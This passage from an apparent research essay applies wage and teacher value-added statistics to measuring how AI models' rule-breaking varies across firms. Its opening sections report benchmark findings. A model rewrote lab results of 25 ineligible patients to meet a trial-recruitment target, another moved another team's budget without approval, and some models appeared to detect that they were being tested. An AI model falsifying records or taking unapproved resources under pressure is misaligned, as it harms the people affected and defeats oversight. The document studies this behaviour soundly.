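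### Experiments that vary the model and the pressure

ODCV-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on whether slopes differ. It has 40 scenarios, each in two versions with the same files and tools. One version orders the agent to achieve a result, and the other only makes clear that the result matters. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. A model given the order rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

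The table shows five of the twelve models. The last two columns count the scenarios in which a model broke the rules in one version but not the other.

| Model | Violations, result matters | Violations, result ordered | Only when it matters | Only when ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.5% | 45.0% | 1 | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% | 4 | 3 |
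| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If GPT-5.5 really behaves better under a direct order while GPT-OSS-120B behaves worse, no change of scale can remove the interaction. But GPT-5.5's result comes from five scenarios, and a four-to-one split could easily occur by chance. Claude Opus 4.7's slope is unknown because it never broke a rule. Either it does not respond to this kind of pressure, or the pressure was too weak to show a response.

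The description of the job also made a large difference. In two scenarios, the agent had nearly the same task, which was to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. Across the models, agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal application. A firm's effect could therefore depend heavily on wording that nobody at the firm regards as an incentive.

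Järviniemi and colleagues tested many more features of the environment. They built 11 settings, such as an assistant that sorts workplace messages, and varied 12 factors in them independently and at random. Some factors gave a model a reason to misbehave, such as a conflict between its goal and the wishes of the people it worked for. Others should have been irrelevant, such as the date or the amount of filler text. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Their regression used the odds scale and gave each pairing of model and setting its own constant, so it did not assume that the effects of models and settings are additive.

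Filler text produced the clearest reversal, making unsanctioned behaviour more common in Anthropic's models and less common in Meta's. It had little effect on Google's. Firms differ in how much irrelevant material their agents read, so one developer's models could look worse at some firms and better at others.

Goal conflict usually increased unsanctioned behaviour, especially in the three Claude 4.5 models. Much of the effect in these models came from a setting in which a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without a conflict, the models almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because the delay mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have a harmless explanation. A steep slope therefore isn't enough to show that a model responds to a situation for a bad reason.

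In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) asked which kinds of pressure matter. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget without approval. Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

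Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. In variants where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task. Similarly, in the simulated businesses that Ling, Han and Wang studied, models followed the rules until no lawful action could meet the target. For a study of lenders, Z should therefore measure whether agents can meet the target lawfully, not just how high the target is. The response may also jump suddenly once they no longer can, in which case a straight line would fit badly.

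Models behaved differently even when the official procedure was blocked. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. But each model had only 21 runs with a blocked procedure, too few to estimate its slope precisely. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, 13 of 18 blocked runs ended in a shortcut. Adding either a policy reminder or an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4. These remedies worked better on Gemini Pro than on Gemini Flash, so the benefit of a safeguard can also depend on the model.

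### How large the interaction is

The medical study by Wang and colleagues put a figure on the interaction, though for success at tasks and not for misconduct. They ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. Because every model ran in every scaffold, they could divide the variation in scores exactly:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
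| Scaffold | 12% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 12% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 18% |

With only one run per pairing, nobody could tell an interaction from luck. Even with three, luck inflates the interaction's share. In a design of this size, run-to-run differences that account for 18% of the variation would by themselves create an apparent interaction of about 6%, so perhaps half of the interaction's 12% is real. This is the same problem as limited mobility bias.

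Wang and colleagues also report that no scaffold was best for every model. On clinical calculations, one scaffold led for three of the models and two others led for one model each. However, the leading scaffold's advantage was statistically clear in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed a planning tool from their own scaffold. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 18 percentage points, while a Qwen model's did not change.

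*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactions mattered. It repeated every combination of model, reasoning method and test 30 times. Most of the explained variation came from differences in how systems ranked from test to test and from question to question, together with the difficulty of the questions.

### What simulated settings leave out

These experiments avoid the selection problem, but they leave out how firms respond to a model's conduct. A lender that sees violations rise under model B may rewrite its instructions or add human checks, which would shrink the gap between the models. The lender's records would then show the combined effect of the model's response to pressure and the lender's changes.

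Li and colleagues say their benchmark lacks this kind of organisational feedback, as well as long-term memory, cooperation between agents and lasting relationships with users. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that nothing irreversible happens in their tasks. A loan agent might behave better than these tests suggest because its instructions have been corrected many times, or worse because small breaches have become routine in the files it consults.

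Researchers also choose settings that produce the behaviour they want to study. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised their settings until they saw more. They used randomly chosen models and factors when making the revisions, which protects the comparisons between factors, but they say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings. Some models also recognised that they were being tested. Among those whose reasoning the researchers could read, this was most common in the Claude 4.5 models, which also had the largest response to goal conflict. Part of that response could therefore be a reaction to being tested.

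### Complex work may widen the gaps

The experiments show that interactions occur, but not which firms should have large ones. Dessein and Santos's theory predicts that managers, who can't attend to everything, will concentrate on the areas they know best when the environment is complex. A manager who knows slightly more about costs than sales might spend most of the week on costs, so a small difference in expertise becomes a large difference in how the firm behaves. In a simpler environment, managers divide their attention in a way that reduces such differences.

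An AI agent's attention is also limited, by the amount of text it can process and the number of steps it can take. If the theory applies to agents, two models might treat a salaried applicant with one payslip almost identically but differ sharply over a self-employed applicant with income from four sources. Researchers could test this by comparing the models on simple and complex applications at the same lender. They should compare odds ratios as well as differences in violation rates, because complex applications probably produce more violations under every model, and the difference in rates could therefore grow even if the odds ratio stayed the same.

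### Testing whether the effects add up

The simplest test compares firms that switched models in opposite directions. The users' guide by Bonhomme and colleagues illustrates the idea with wages. If worker and firm effects are additive, one worker gains as much by moving from firm 2 to firm 1 as another loses by moving from firm 1 to firm 2. Similarly, after the period effect is subtracted, violations should rise as much at lenders that switch from A to B as they fall at lenders that switch from B to A. If lenders like firm 1 make the first switch and lenders like firm 2 make the second, violations rise by 6 in the first group and fall by 18 in the second, so the additive equation fails.

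The test can also miss an interaction. If both kinds of lender are equally common in each direction, violations rise by 12 in one direction and fall by 12 in the other, so the test passes when it should fail. The researcher should therefore compare opposite moves among similar firms. An asymmetry can also have causes other than an interaction, such as staff keeping bad habits they learned from model B after the firm stops using it.

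Another test looks for patterns in the residuals. Fitted to all four records in the first table of this section, the additive equation gives these results:

| | Actual | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, model A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Firm 1, model B | 16 | 19 | −3 |
| Firm 2, model A | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Firm 2, model B | 48 | 45 | 3 |

With many firms, the researcher would group them by how careful they are and average each model's residuals within each group. If model and firm effects are additive, every average should be close to zero. The researcher should use one part of the records to form the groups and another to calculate the residuals, because otherwise a firm that was merely unlucky would land in the wrong group and create a false pattern.

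Economists have often relied on a weaker check, whether allowing interactions improves the regression's fit. In the four records above, the interaction accounts for only 4% of the variance, even though model B's effect is three times as large at firm 2 as at firm 1. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (Crippa, 2025) cites work by Kline showing that such comparisons can mislead, and develops a formal test to replace them.

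Crippa adds one term to the additive equation, the product of the two effects multiplied by a single number that is the same for every pairing. If the number is zero, the effects simply add up. Estimating it requires pairs of firms that have both used the same two models, as firms 1 and 2 now have. The basic calculation is the difference between the two gaps:

(48 − 30) − (16 − 10) = 12

Any one such figure could be due to chance, so the test combines many of them. The sign of each figure depends on which firm and which model come first, and real interactions may cancel out unless the researcher orders the firms and models consistently. The order must not come from the violation rates themselves, because random errors in those rates would bias the result. For lenders, the researcher could order the firms by sales target and the models by their results in a laboratory test.

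In wage data, each such comparison needs a pair of workers who have both worked for the same two employers, and Crippa shows that such pairs can be abundant. Suitable pairs should be common in AI data too, since 100 lenders that have all used models A and B provide 50 separate pairs. But the test detects only interactions of this form. If model B is unusually bad at medium-sized lenders and normal elsewhere, the test could miss it.

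In Crippa's application to World Bank projects, better managers made more difference in countries where projects tended to go badly. Crippa also shows that ignoring an interaction can hide sorting, so that estimates from the additive equation show no tendency for high-effect units to pair up even when they do.

### Groups of firms instead of single firms

Once a test rejects additivity, the researcher needs a more flexible equation, but not one with a separate slope for each of 2,000 firms. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2018), in *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, dealt with the same problem by putting firms into groups. Their data covered 599,775 Swedish men at 43,826 firms. They proceeded as follows:

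1. Sort the firms into ten classes with similar distributions of pay, using a standard clustering method called k-means.
2. Assume that there are a few types of worker, six in the main analysis, without deciding in advance who belongs to which.
3. Use workers who changed employer to estimate what each type earns in each class of firm, with no requirement that the effects add up.

A simpler version gives each class of firm its own constant and slope, so a worker's ability can matter more in one class than another.

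Low-paid types of worker gained the most from working in a high-paying class of firm. But allowing every interaction between worker type and firm class raised the share of variance explained only from 74.8% to 75.8%. Bonhomme and colleagues also calculated that assigning workers to firms at random would raise average log earnings by only 0.5%, whereas an additive equation implies no change. The 10th percentile would rise by 2.6%.

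With ten groups of lenders and 20 models, the same approach would need 200 averages, and a large dataset could supply many of them. However, grouping lenders by their overall violation rates would partly group them by the models they use. It would be better to group them by their violation rates under one widely used model, or by their targets and the amount of human review.

### Why the success of additivity with wages is only partly reassuring

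A labour economist might reply that this is unnecessary, because additive equations describe wages well. The Swedish results support that view. Card, Heining and Kline also judged additivity a good approximation for German wages, after plotting pay before and after job changes. In the medical experiment, the model's own effect was several times as large as the interaction. An additive equation may therefore be good enough for ranking models on average.

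But these wage studies use the logarithm of pay, so they support equal percentage effects rather than equal effects in kronor or euros. For AI, the closest equivalent is the odds scale, on which the effects in the first table nearly add up. The fit for wages may also reflect how employers set pay. Bonhomme and colleagues suggest that unions may help explain why Swedish firms pay similar workers similar amounts. AI models have no comparable institution that makes a sales target affect them all equally.

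The approximation sometimes fails even for wages. The users' guide cites studies in which the same employers pay different premiums to men and women, and to different racial groups. It also lists settings other than wages where interactions are important, including surgeons in hospitals and banks that lend to firms. A surgeon's results depend on the hospital's equipment and staff, much as an agent's conduct depends on its instructions and tools.

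Violations are also rare, which makes a good overall fit less informative. Suppose 95% of lenders set targets that agents can meet lawfully, and at those lenders models A and B differ by 1 violation per 1,000 decisions. At the other 5%, the models differ by 60 per 1,000. An additive equation would report a gap of about 4, which overstates the difference at most lenders and greatly understates it at the 5% where the choice of model matters most.

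## Testing whether estimated model effects predict behaviour elsewhere

A researcher can check estimated model effects by using them to forecast violations at lenders whose records were not used in the estimates. If model B really causes 6 more violations per 1,000 decisions than model A, these lenders should also see about 6 more per 1,000 when they switch from A to B. Education economists developed such tests during a long dispute over whether statistics can identify good teachers.

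### What a teacher's score might really measure

A teacher's value added is an estimate of how much that teacher raises pupils' test scores. Researchers usually predict each pupil's score from the previous year's scores and other traits, then credit the teacher with the average gap between actual and predicted scores. Several American school districts began evaluating teachers this way, so errors in the estimates could affect teachers' careers.

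Estimates of teacher effects may partly reflect which pupils each teacher was given. *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (Kane and Staiger, 2008) mentions principals who favour certain colleagues and parents who press for a particular teacher. A teacher who gets the most motivated pupils every year would look better than she is, because past scores don't fully capture motivation. Similarly, when lenders change models and sales targets together, the estimated model effects may partly reflect the new targets.

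### Shrinking noisy estimates

Even without such bias, raw estimates make poor forecasts. The models with the highest estimated violation rates are usually there partly through bad luck, which won't follow them to other firms. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average. The researcher multiplies the estimate by its reliability:

reliability = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ number of firms)

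The signal variance measures how much the models' true effects differ. The noise variance measures how much one firm's result with a model varies around that model's true effect. Suppose the signal variance is 9, the noise variance is 81 and nine firms have used the model. The reliability of its estimated effect is 9 ÷ (9 + 81 ÷ 9) = 0.5, so if the estimate is 6 violations above average, the forecast is 0.5 × 6 = 3 above average. With the same estimate, the forecast would be 5.4 if 81 firms had used the model and 0.6 if only one had.

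The formula counts firms instead of decisions because some noise affects all of a firm's decisions at once. Kane and Staiger give the example of a dog barking on the day of a test, which testing more pupils in the class would not average out. In maths, such class-wide disturbances had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the teachers' own effects. Similarly, if a lender's credit data are faulty for a month, a million decisions made that month are little better than one observation.

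To estimate the signal variance, Kane and Staiger calculated how closely each teacher's results in one year matched those in the next. A researcher studying AI could split the firms into two random halves and calculate the covariance between the models' estimated effects in each, although this would be imprecise with only a handful of models. The covariance excludes luck, which differs between the halves, but includes any bias they share. If lenders everywhere raise their targets when they adopt model B, B will look bad in both halves, and the estimated signal variance will include the effect of the higher targets.

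### Random assignment in Los Angeles

Kane and Staiger tested for this kind of bias with an experiment. Principals in Los Angeles drew up class lists for pairs of teachers and had to be equally satisfied whichever teacher took each class. The school district then randomly decided whether to swap the lists. The analysis covered 78 pairs of classes with 3,194 pupils.

The researchers had already estimated each teacher's value added from the four years before the experiment and shrunk the estimates. They used the difference between the two teachers' estimates in each pair to predict the difference between their classes' scores at the end of the year, then regressed the actual differences on the predicted ones. The slope of this regression is the forecast coefficient. If it is 1, teachers whose estimates are 1 point apart have classes whose scores are 1 point apart on average.

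When the estimates took account of pupils' past scores and other traits, the slope was 0.85 in maths and 0.99 in English, and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1. Kane and Staiger expected slopes slightly below 1 because about 15% of pupils changed teacher during the year. However, the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for maths runs from about 0.5 to 1.2, so the true slope could have been much lower.

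A slope can also be too high. When Kane and Staiger gave each pupil a separate constant, the slopes were about 2, so this method understated the differences between teachers by about half.

### Teachers who change schools or grades

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, obtained a more precise answer without an experiment, by using ordinary turnover as teachers changed grade, moved to another school or left the district. Their records covered 20 years, about 2.5 million children and 18 million test scores in a large city district, later identified as New York.

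In an example from Chetty and colleagues, a school has three fourth-grade classes. One teacher leaves, and the replacement's estimated value added is 0.3 higher. If the estimates are right, the average score for the whole grade should rise by 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1. Because the average covers the whole grade, it doesn't matter which pupils the school puts in the new teacher's class. Chetty and colleagues estimated value added without data from the two years they were comparing, so that a lucky class could not affect both the forecast and the result.

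The slope was 0.974. Forecast bias, defined as 1 minus the slope, was 2.6%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 9.1%. The table shows how the slope depends on what the estimates take into account.

| What the estimates take into account | Los Angeles, maths | Los Angeles, English | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores and other traits | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Other traits only | not reported | not reported | 0.55 |
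| Almost nothing | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Past scores therefore removed most of the bias. The nearest equivalent for a lender is its own earlier violation rate.

Chetty and colleagues also checked whether schools were improving in other ways when better teachers arrived. In middle schools, where pupils have separate teachers for maths and English, a better maths teacher had almost no effect on English scores. A researcher could run the same check on work that doesn't involve AI, such as handling cash in branches. If violations in that work also change when the lender changes models, something at the lender other than the model is probably responsible.

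### Teachers who seem to affect the past

Jesse Rothstein proposed a different test in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound method should show no such effect. Three common methods produced large effects in data from North Carolina. An early draft, *Do Value-Added Models Add Value?* (2007), reported that with a simple method, fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on fourth-grade progress were nearly as large as those on fifth-grade progress. This is probably because schools assign pupils to teachers partly based on the pupils' recent progress.

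This test can detect sorting, but it does not measure how much harm it does. Chetty and colleagues found the same sorting in New York, yet scores from two years earlier accounted for only about 2% of the forecast. Those scores added little information beyond the previous year's scores, and most of that information was unrelated to value added. Chetty and colleagues report that Rothstein agreed in correspondence that value added can be biased when the test finds no sorting and unbiased when it finds some.

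For AI, the researcher would take a period when all the lenders still use model A and test whether the model each lender adopts next predicts the change in its violations during that period. Suppose that from the first quarter to the second, violations rise by 2 per 1,000 decisions at lenders that will adopt B in July, and fall by 2 at lenders that will adopt C. Neither B nor C can have caused these changes. If both trends continue, B will look worse than C after July even if the two models behave identically.

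The false arrival date test described earlier could miss this problem if the researcher pools all the switches, because the average change before July is zero. The future-model test detects it by grouping lenders by the model they adopt next. Neither test can detect a new sales target that arrives with the new model.

### The dispute over the New York results

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017), Rothstein repeated the turnover study in North Carolina and got a slope of 1.03. But changes in teachers' value added also predicted changes in pupils' prior-year scores, with a slope of 0.144 where it should have been 0. Rothstein concluded that turnover was not a valid substitute for random assignment, and that the true forecast coefficient was about 0.85.

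Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017) that the test fails because it uses the same past scores on both sides. Suppose a whole school does unusually well in maths in 1993, perhaps because the exam happened to suit its lessons. This raises the past scores of the pupils who enter fifth grade in 1994. It also raises the estimated value added of their fifth-grade teacher, who was already at the school in 1993. If she leaves after 1994, the next group of pupils will have lower past scores and a teacher with lower estimated value added, even though nobody sorted the pupils.

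When Chetty and colleagues excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the slope for past scores in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052. When they excluded all teachers who had moved within a school, it fell to 0.031. Rothstein had anticipated this explanation and found that value added also predicted changes in pupils' demographic traits, which luck in past tests can't explain. But the slope for those traits was only 0.035, and it fell to 0.001 when Rothstein included classes that the original method had left out.

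The other main disagreement was over the missing classes, whose teachers had no record from other years. Chetty and colleagues usually dropped these classes. Rothstein argued that dropping them lets the sorting of pupils between classes affect the comparison again, so he kept them and treated their teachers as average. This lowered the slope from 1.03 to 0.90, and adjusting for pupils' past scores lowered it to 0.86.

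Chetty and colleagues replied that treating the missing teachers as average introduces its own error, because teachers at the same school tend to be alike. In simulated data with a true slope of 1, this assumption produced a slope of about 0.93. In parts of the real data where no teacher was missing, the slope was 0.99 in New York, 1.08 in North Carolina and 0.97 in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles figure comes from *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* (2014), which also concluded that value added was a valid predictor and that the result of Rothstein's test reflected overlapping data.

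The reply is persuasive about the overlap, since removing it nearly eliminates the link with past scores. The slope also stays near 1 where no data are missing, which would be hard to explain if missing data on teachers had hidden a large bias. The remaining disagreement is fairly small, because teachers account for about 85% of the predicted differences even under the lower estimates.

### The same test for AI models

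With lenders and models in place of schools and teachers, the steps are:

1. Choose the switches to forecast, and set aside all records from the lenders involved.
2. Estimate the model effects from the other lenders' records, and shrink them.
3. Forecast the change at each lender that was set aside. This is the new model's effect minus the old model's, multiplied by the share of decisions that moved from one to the other.
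4. Measure the actual change across all of that lender's decisions, and subtract the change at lenders that kept their models.
5. Regress the actual changes on the forecasts.

The first step avoids the overlap that caused problems in the teacher studies. Leaving out only the months around a switch is not enough, because an unusual month from the previous year could still affect both the estimated model effects and the lender's own record. Researchers should set aside lenders with the same owner as a group.

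The third and fourth steps average over the whole lender, in the same way as averaging over a school grade. Suppose model B commits 3 more violations per 1,000 decisions than model A and replaces A on a third of a lender's applications. The forecast for the whole lender is a rise of 1 violation per 1,000 decisions. If the lender gives B only the simplest applications, B's own record will look too good, but the lender's overall rate will not, because it still includes the difficult applications that A handles.

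Some lenders will switch to models that no other lender has used. Treating such a model as average would repeat the error that Chetty and colleagues identified, since successive models from one developer may behave alike. Suppose model A is 4 violations above average and its successor is 3 above. A researcher who assumes the successor is average will forecast a fall of 4, but the actual fall will be 1. Many such switches would push the slope towards 0.25 even if every estimated effect were correct. It is better to leave these switches out, or to use the average effect of the developer's other models.

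The most important choice is which switches to use. Before Chetty and colleagues used staff turnover, they used value added to predict the scores of the teacher's pupils in a different year, and the slope was 0.998. They point out that it had to be close to 1 by construction, because teachers who always get strong pupils will have high-scoring pupils every year.

Forecasts of voluntary switches have the same weakness. In an earlier example, model B lowered a lender's violations by 2, but the lender raised its sales target at the same time, so violations rose by 3 overall. If other lenders do the same when they adopt B, a forecast of 3 will be correct for all of them, and the slope will be 1. But if a developer retires model A and lenders that have not changed their targets must move to B, their violations will fall by 2. The forecast will still be a rise of 3, which has the wrong sign.

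The test should therefore use switches that lenders did not choose, such as those that follow a model's retirement, or switches that a lender assigned at random. A forced switch may also cause disruption that adds violations. If it adds the same number whichever model the lender moves to, the regression's constant will absorb them and the slope will not change.

### What a slope of 1 proves

When the switches are suitable, a slope of 1 shows that the forecasts are the right size on average, but the estimates for individual models may still be wrong. In this example, every row pools the same number of lenders, enough that chance hardly matters.

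| Switch | Forecast change in violations | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 4.5 |
| B to A | −4 | −4.5 |
| A to C | 2 | 1 |
| C to A | −2 | −1 |

The slope is exactly 1, even though switching to model C adds only half as many violations as forecast. The forecasts for B are slightly too small, which offsets the error for C in the regression.

Chetty and colleagues consider such exact cancellation an unlikely coincidence. Rothstein disagrees, citing Horváth's estimate that teachers' true effects and the bias in their scores correlate at −0.3. With that correlation, Rothstein's formula gives a slope of exactly 1 if the biases are typically 30% as large as the true differences between teachers. Rothstein also calculates that if the slope is 0.85, evaluations based on value added would misclassify about 25% of teachers, even under favourable assumptions. Chetty and colleagues reply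 that turnover studies can't measure errors for individual teachers, which could be even larger than Rothstein suggests.

The kind of error that matters depends on the decision. A regulator may want to know how much violations would fall if lenders moved to models with better estimates. In that case, a forecast bias of 10% means the fall would be 10% smaller than expected. If lenders are about to drop model C because of its estimate, they and the model's developer need to know whether that estimate is right.

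Forecasts with a slope of 1 can also leave much of the variation unexplained. In the Los Angeles experiment, the best estimates accounted for only about 53% of the variation in teachers' effects. The effects may also fade, even when the slope is 1. About half of the effect on maths scores had disappeared a year after pupils left the teacher. A researcher should therefore compare forecasts with violations several months after a switch as well as in the first month.

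Finally, the slope applies only to the kinds of switch in the test. Chetty and colleagues give the example of teachers who only teach advanced maths classes. If none of them moves to an ordinary class, the test can't show whether their scores are comparable with those of other teachers.

Incentives create the same problem for AI. In the example from the previous section, model B had 6 more violations than model A under an ordinary sales target but 18 more under a high one. If every lender in the study has an ordinary target, the test succeeds, because the forecast and the actual change for a switch from A to B are both 6. At a lender with a high target, the same forecast would be too low by 12. The most useful version of the test would estimate the effects at lenders with ordinary targets and forecast the change when lenders with high targets switch models. If models respond differently to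 pressure, the slope may be far from 1, and a model that looked safe under ordinary targets may be among the worst under high ones.

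## Statistical inference with few and similar models

A lender could not use accurate forecasts for models A, B and C to predict how a model that no firm has used yet would behave. To make that prediction, a researcher needs to know which kinds of model tend to break rules. Firms' records contain much less information about kinds of model than about particular models.

### Comparing two models, or two kinds of model

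Suppose 200 lenders have to switch from model A to model B, and their violations rise by an average of 6 per 1,000 decisions relative to lenders that kept their models. If the change varies between lenders with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20 ÷ √200, or about 1.4, ignoring noise in the comparison group. The 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 8.8. With 800 lenders, the standard error would be half as large.

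As with shrinkage, the calculation counts lenders rather than decisions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this can matter in AI tests. One reading test has several questions about each passage, and accounting for that grouping tripled the standard error.

Miller also recommends testing two models on the same questions and analysing the differences, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If the violation rates of A and B are equally variable across lenders and have a correlation of 0.6, comparing the models at the same lenders reduces the variance of the estimated gap by 60%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that with paired comparisons, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of test items, not the small number of models.

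A regulator might want to know whether training that rewards models for finishing tasks makes them break more rules. Developers trained three of the six models in the study this way. The table gives each model's estimated effect, in violations per 1,000 decisions relative to the best model.

| Training | Estimated model effects | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finished tasks | 5, 8, 9 | 7.3 |
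| No such rewards | 0, 1, 4 | 1.7 |

Even with enough lenders to know all six numbers almost exactly, the researcher could not be sure whether another six models would have given the same gap. Models with the same training differ by up to 4 for reasons unrelated to the rewards.

Ignoring it is a version of the fixed-effect fallacy, which Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to claims about AI. An experimenter might test whether people do better with nouns than with verbs and get a clear result that holds only for the words tested. Similarly, a result from the six models here might not hold for other models. Järviniemi and colleagues are likewise more confident in their findings about individual models than in those about trends across their 23 models.

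### How little six models can show

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a gap this large. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six models get the label "rewarded". The real labels give the largest possible gap, and the reversed labels give an equally large gap in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with six models split three and three. With eight models split four and four, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

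An ordinary t-test on the same six numbers gives a p-value of 0.03. This is lower because the t-test assumes that model effects are normally distributed, and six models are too few to check that assumption.

Estimating how much models vary is even harder. With five models and normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the variance between models runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, even if the researcher knows each model's effect exactly. With 20 models, it runs from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate.

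This matters because shrinkage depends on that variance. In the previous section's example, the signal variance was 9, and a model estimated at 6 above average had a forecast of 3. If the 9 was estimated from five models, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 74, and the correct forecast anywhere from 1.6 to 5.4. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its six models as a sample from a larger population and warned of "substantial imprecision" in this variance for the same reason.

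### Frontier models tend to make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that models are independent of each other. If they resemble each other, an average over several models contains less information than their number suggests:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between pairs of models. Eight models with an average correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent models. At that correlation, even a thousand models would count as fewer than 1.7.

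Several studies have measured the correlation between models' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used models to classify software, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates.

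| Models | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | Judging answers | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Five models | Classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 of 5 |
| Small models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 of 30 |

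For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that wrong models gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on questions about Colombian law.

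Averages can also hide how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, although the observed figure is based on just 17 problems.

Not all models are so alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while the other models it tested had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight ones. In their data, mixing models of different ability added much more independent evidence than mixing models from different companies.

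Shared training data are a likely cause, since most developers rely heavily on text from the internet. Developers also use similar training methods, and some train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation. Distillation or shared weights could produce such a match, but nobody has shown that either did.

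Hossain and colleagues tested two other explanations for the similarity of frontier models. They adjusted for question difficulty, because hard questions might mislead every model, but this hardly changed the correlation on their main dataset. They also trained three small models further with rewards, which did not make the models more alike, though the training lasted only 100 steps. They conclude that the cause is still unknown.

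### When similarity helps the comparison

The effective number is the right measure for a question about AI models in general, such as how often they break a lender's rules on average. It can be far too pessimistic for a comparison between two kinds of model, because whatever the two kinds share cancels out. With m models in each group, the variance of the gap, relative to independent models, is

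1 + (m − 1)w − mb

where w is the correlation between models in the same group and b is the correlation between models in different groups. With three models in each group:

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Relative variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.2 |

Similarity is therefore a problem only when models resemble others in their own group much more than those in the other group, which could happen if each group came from a single developer. The evidence on errors is fairly reassuring. Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on one set of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on another. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies.

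However, all these studies measured mistakes on the same questions, not how often models break rules at firms. Two models may make mistakes on the same loan applications and still have very different violation rates. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, for example, compliance differed widely between models under identical conditions. It is still unknown whether models with similar training have similar violation rates. Even if they don't, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the developer if one developer made all three rewarded models.

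### How many models it takes to find a shared error

When every model handles the same cases, a researcher can estimate how much of their error is shared. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used three prompts with each of 16 models to rate transcripts of American primary school maths lessons on four aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. They put the ratings and the teachers' value added on a common scale and defined the error as the squared difference between the two.

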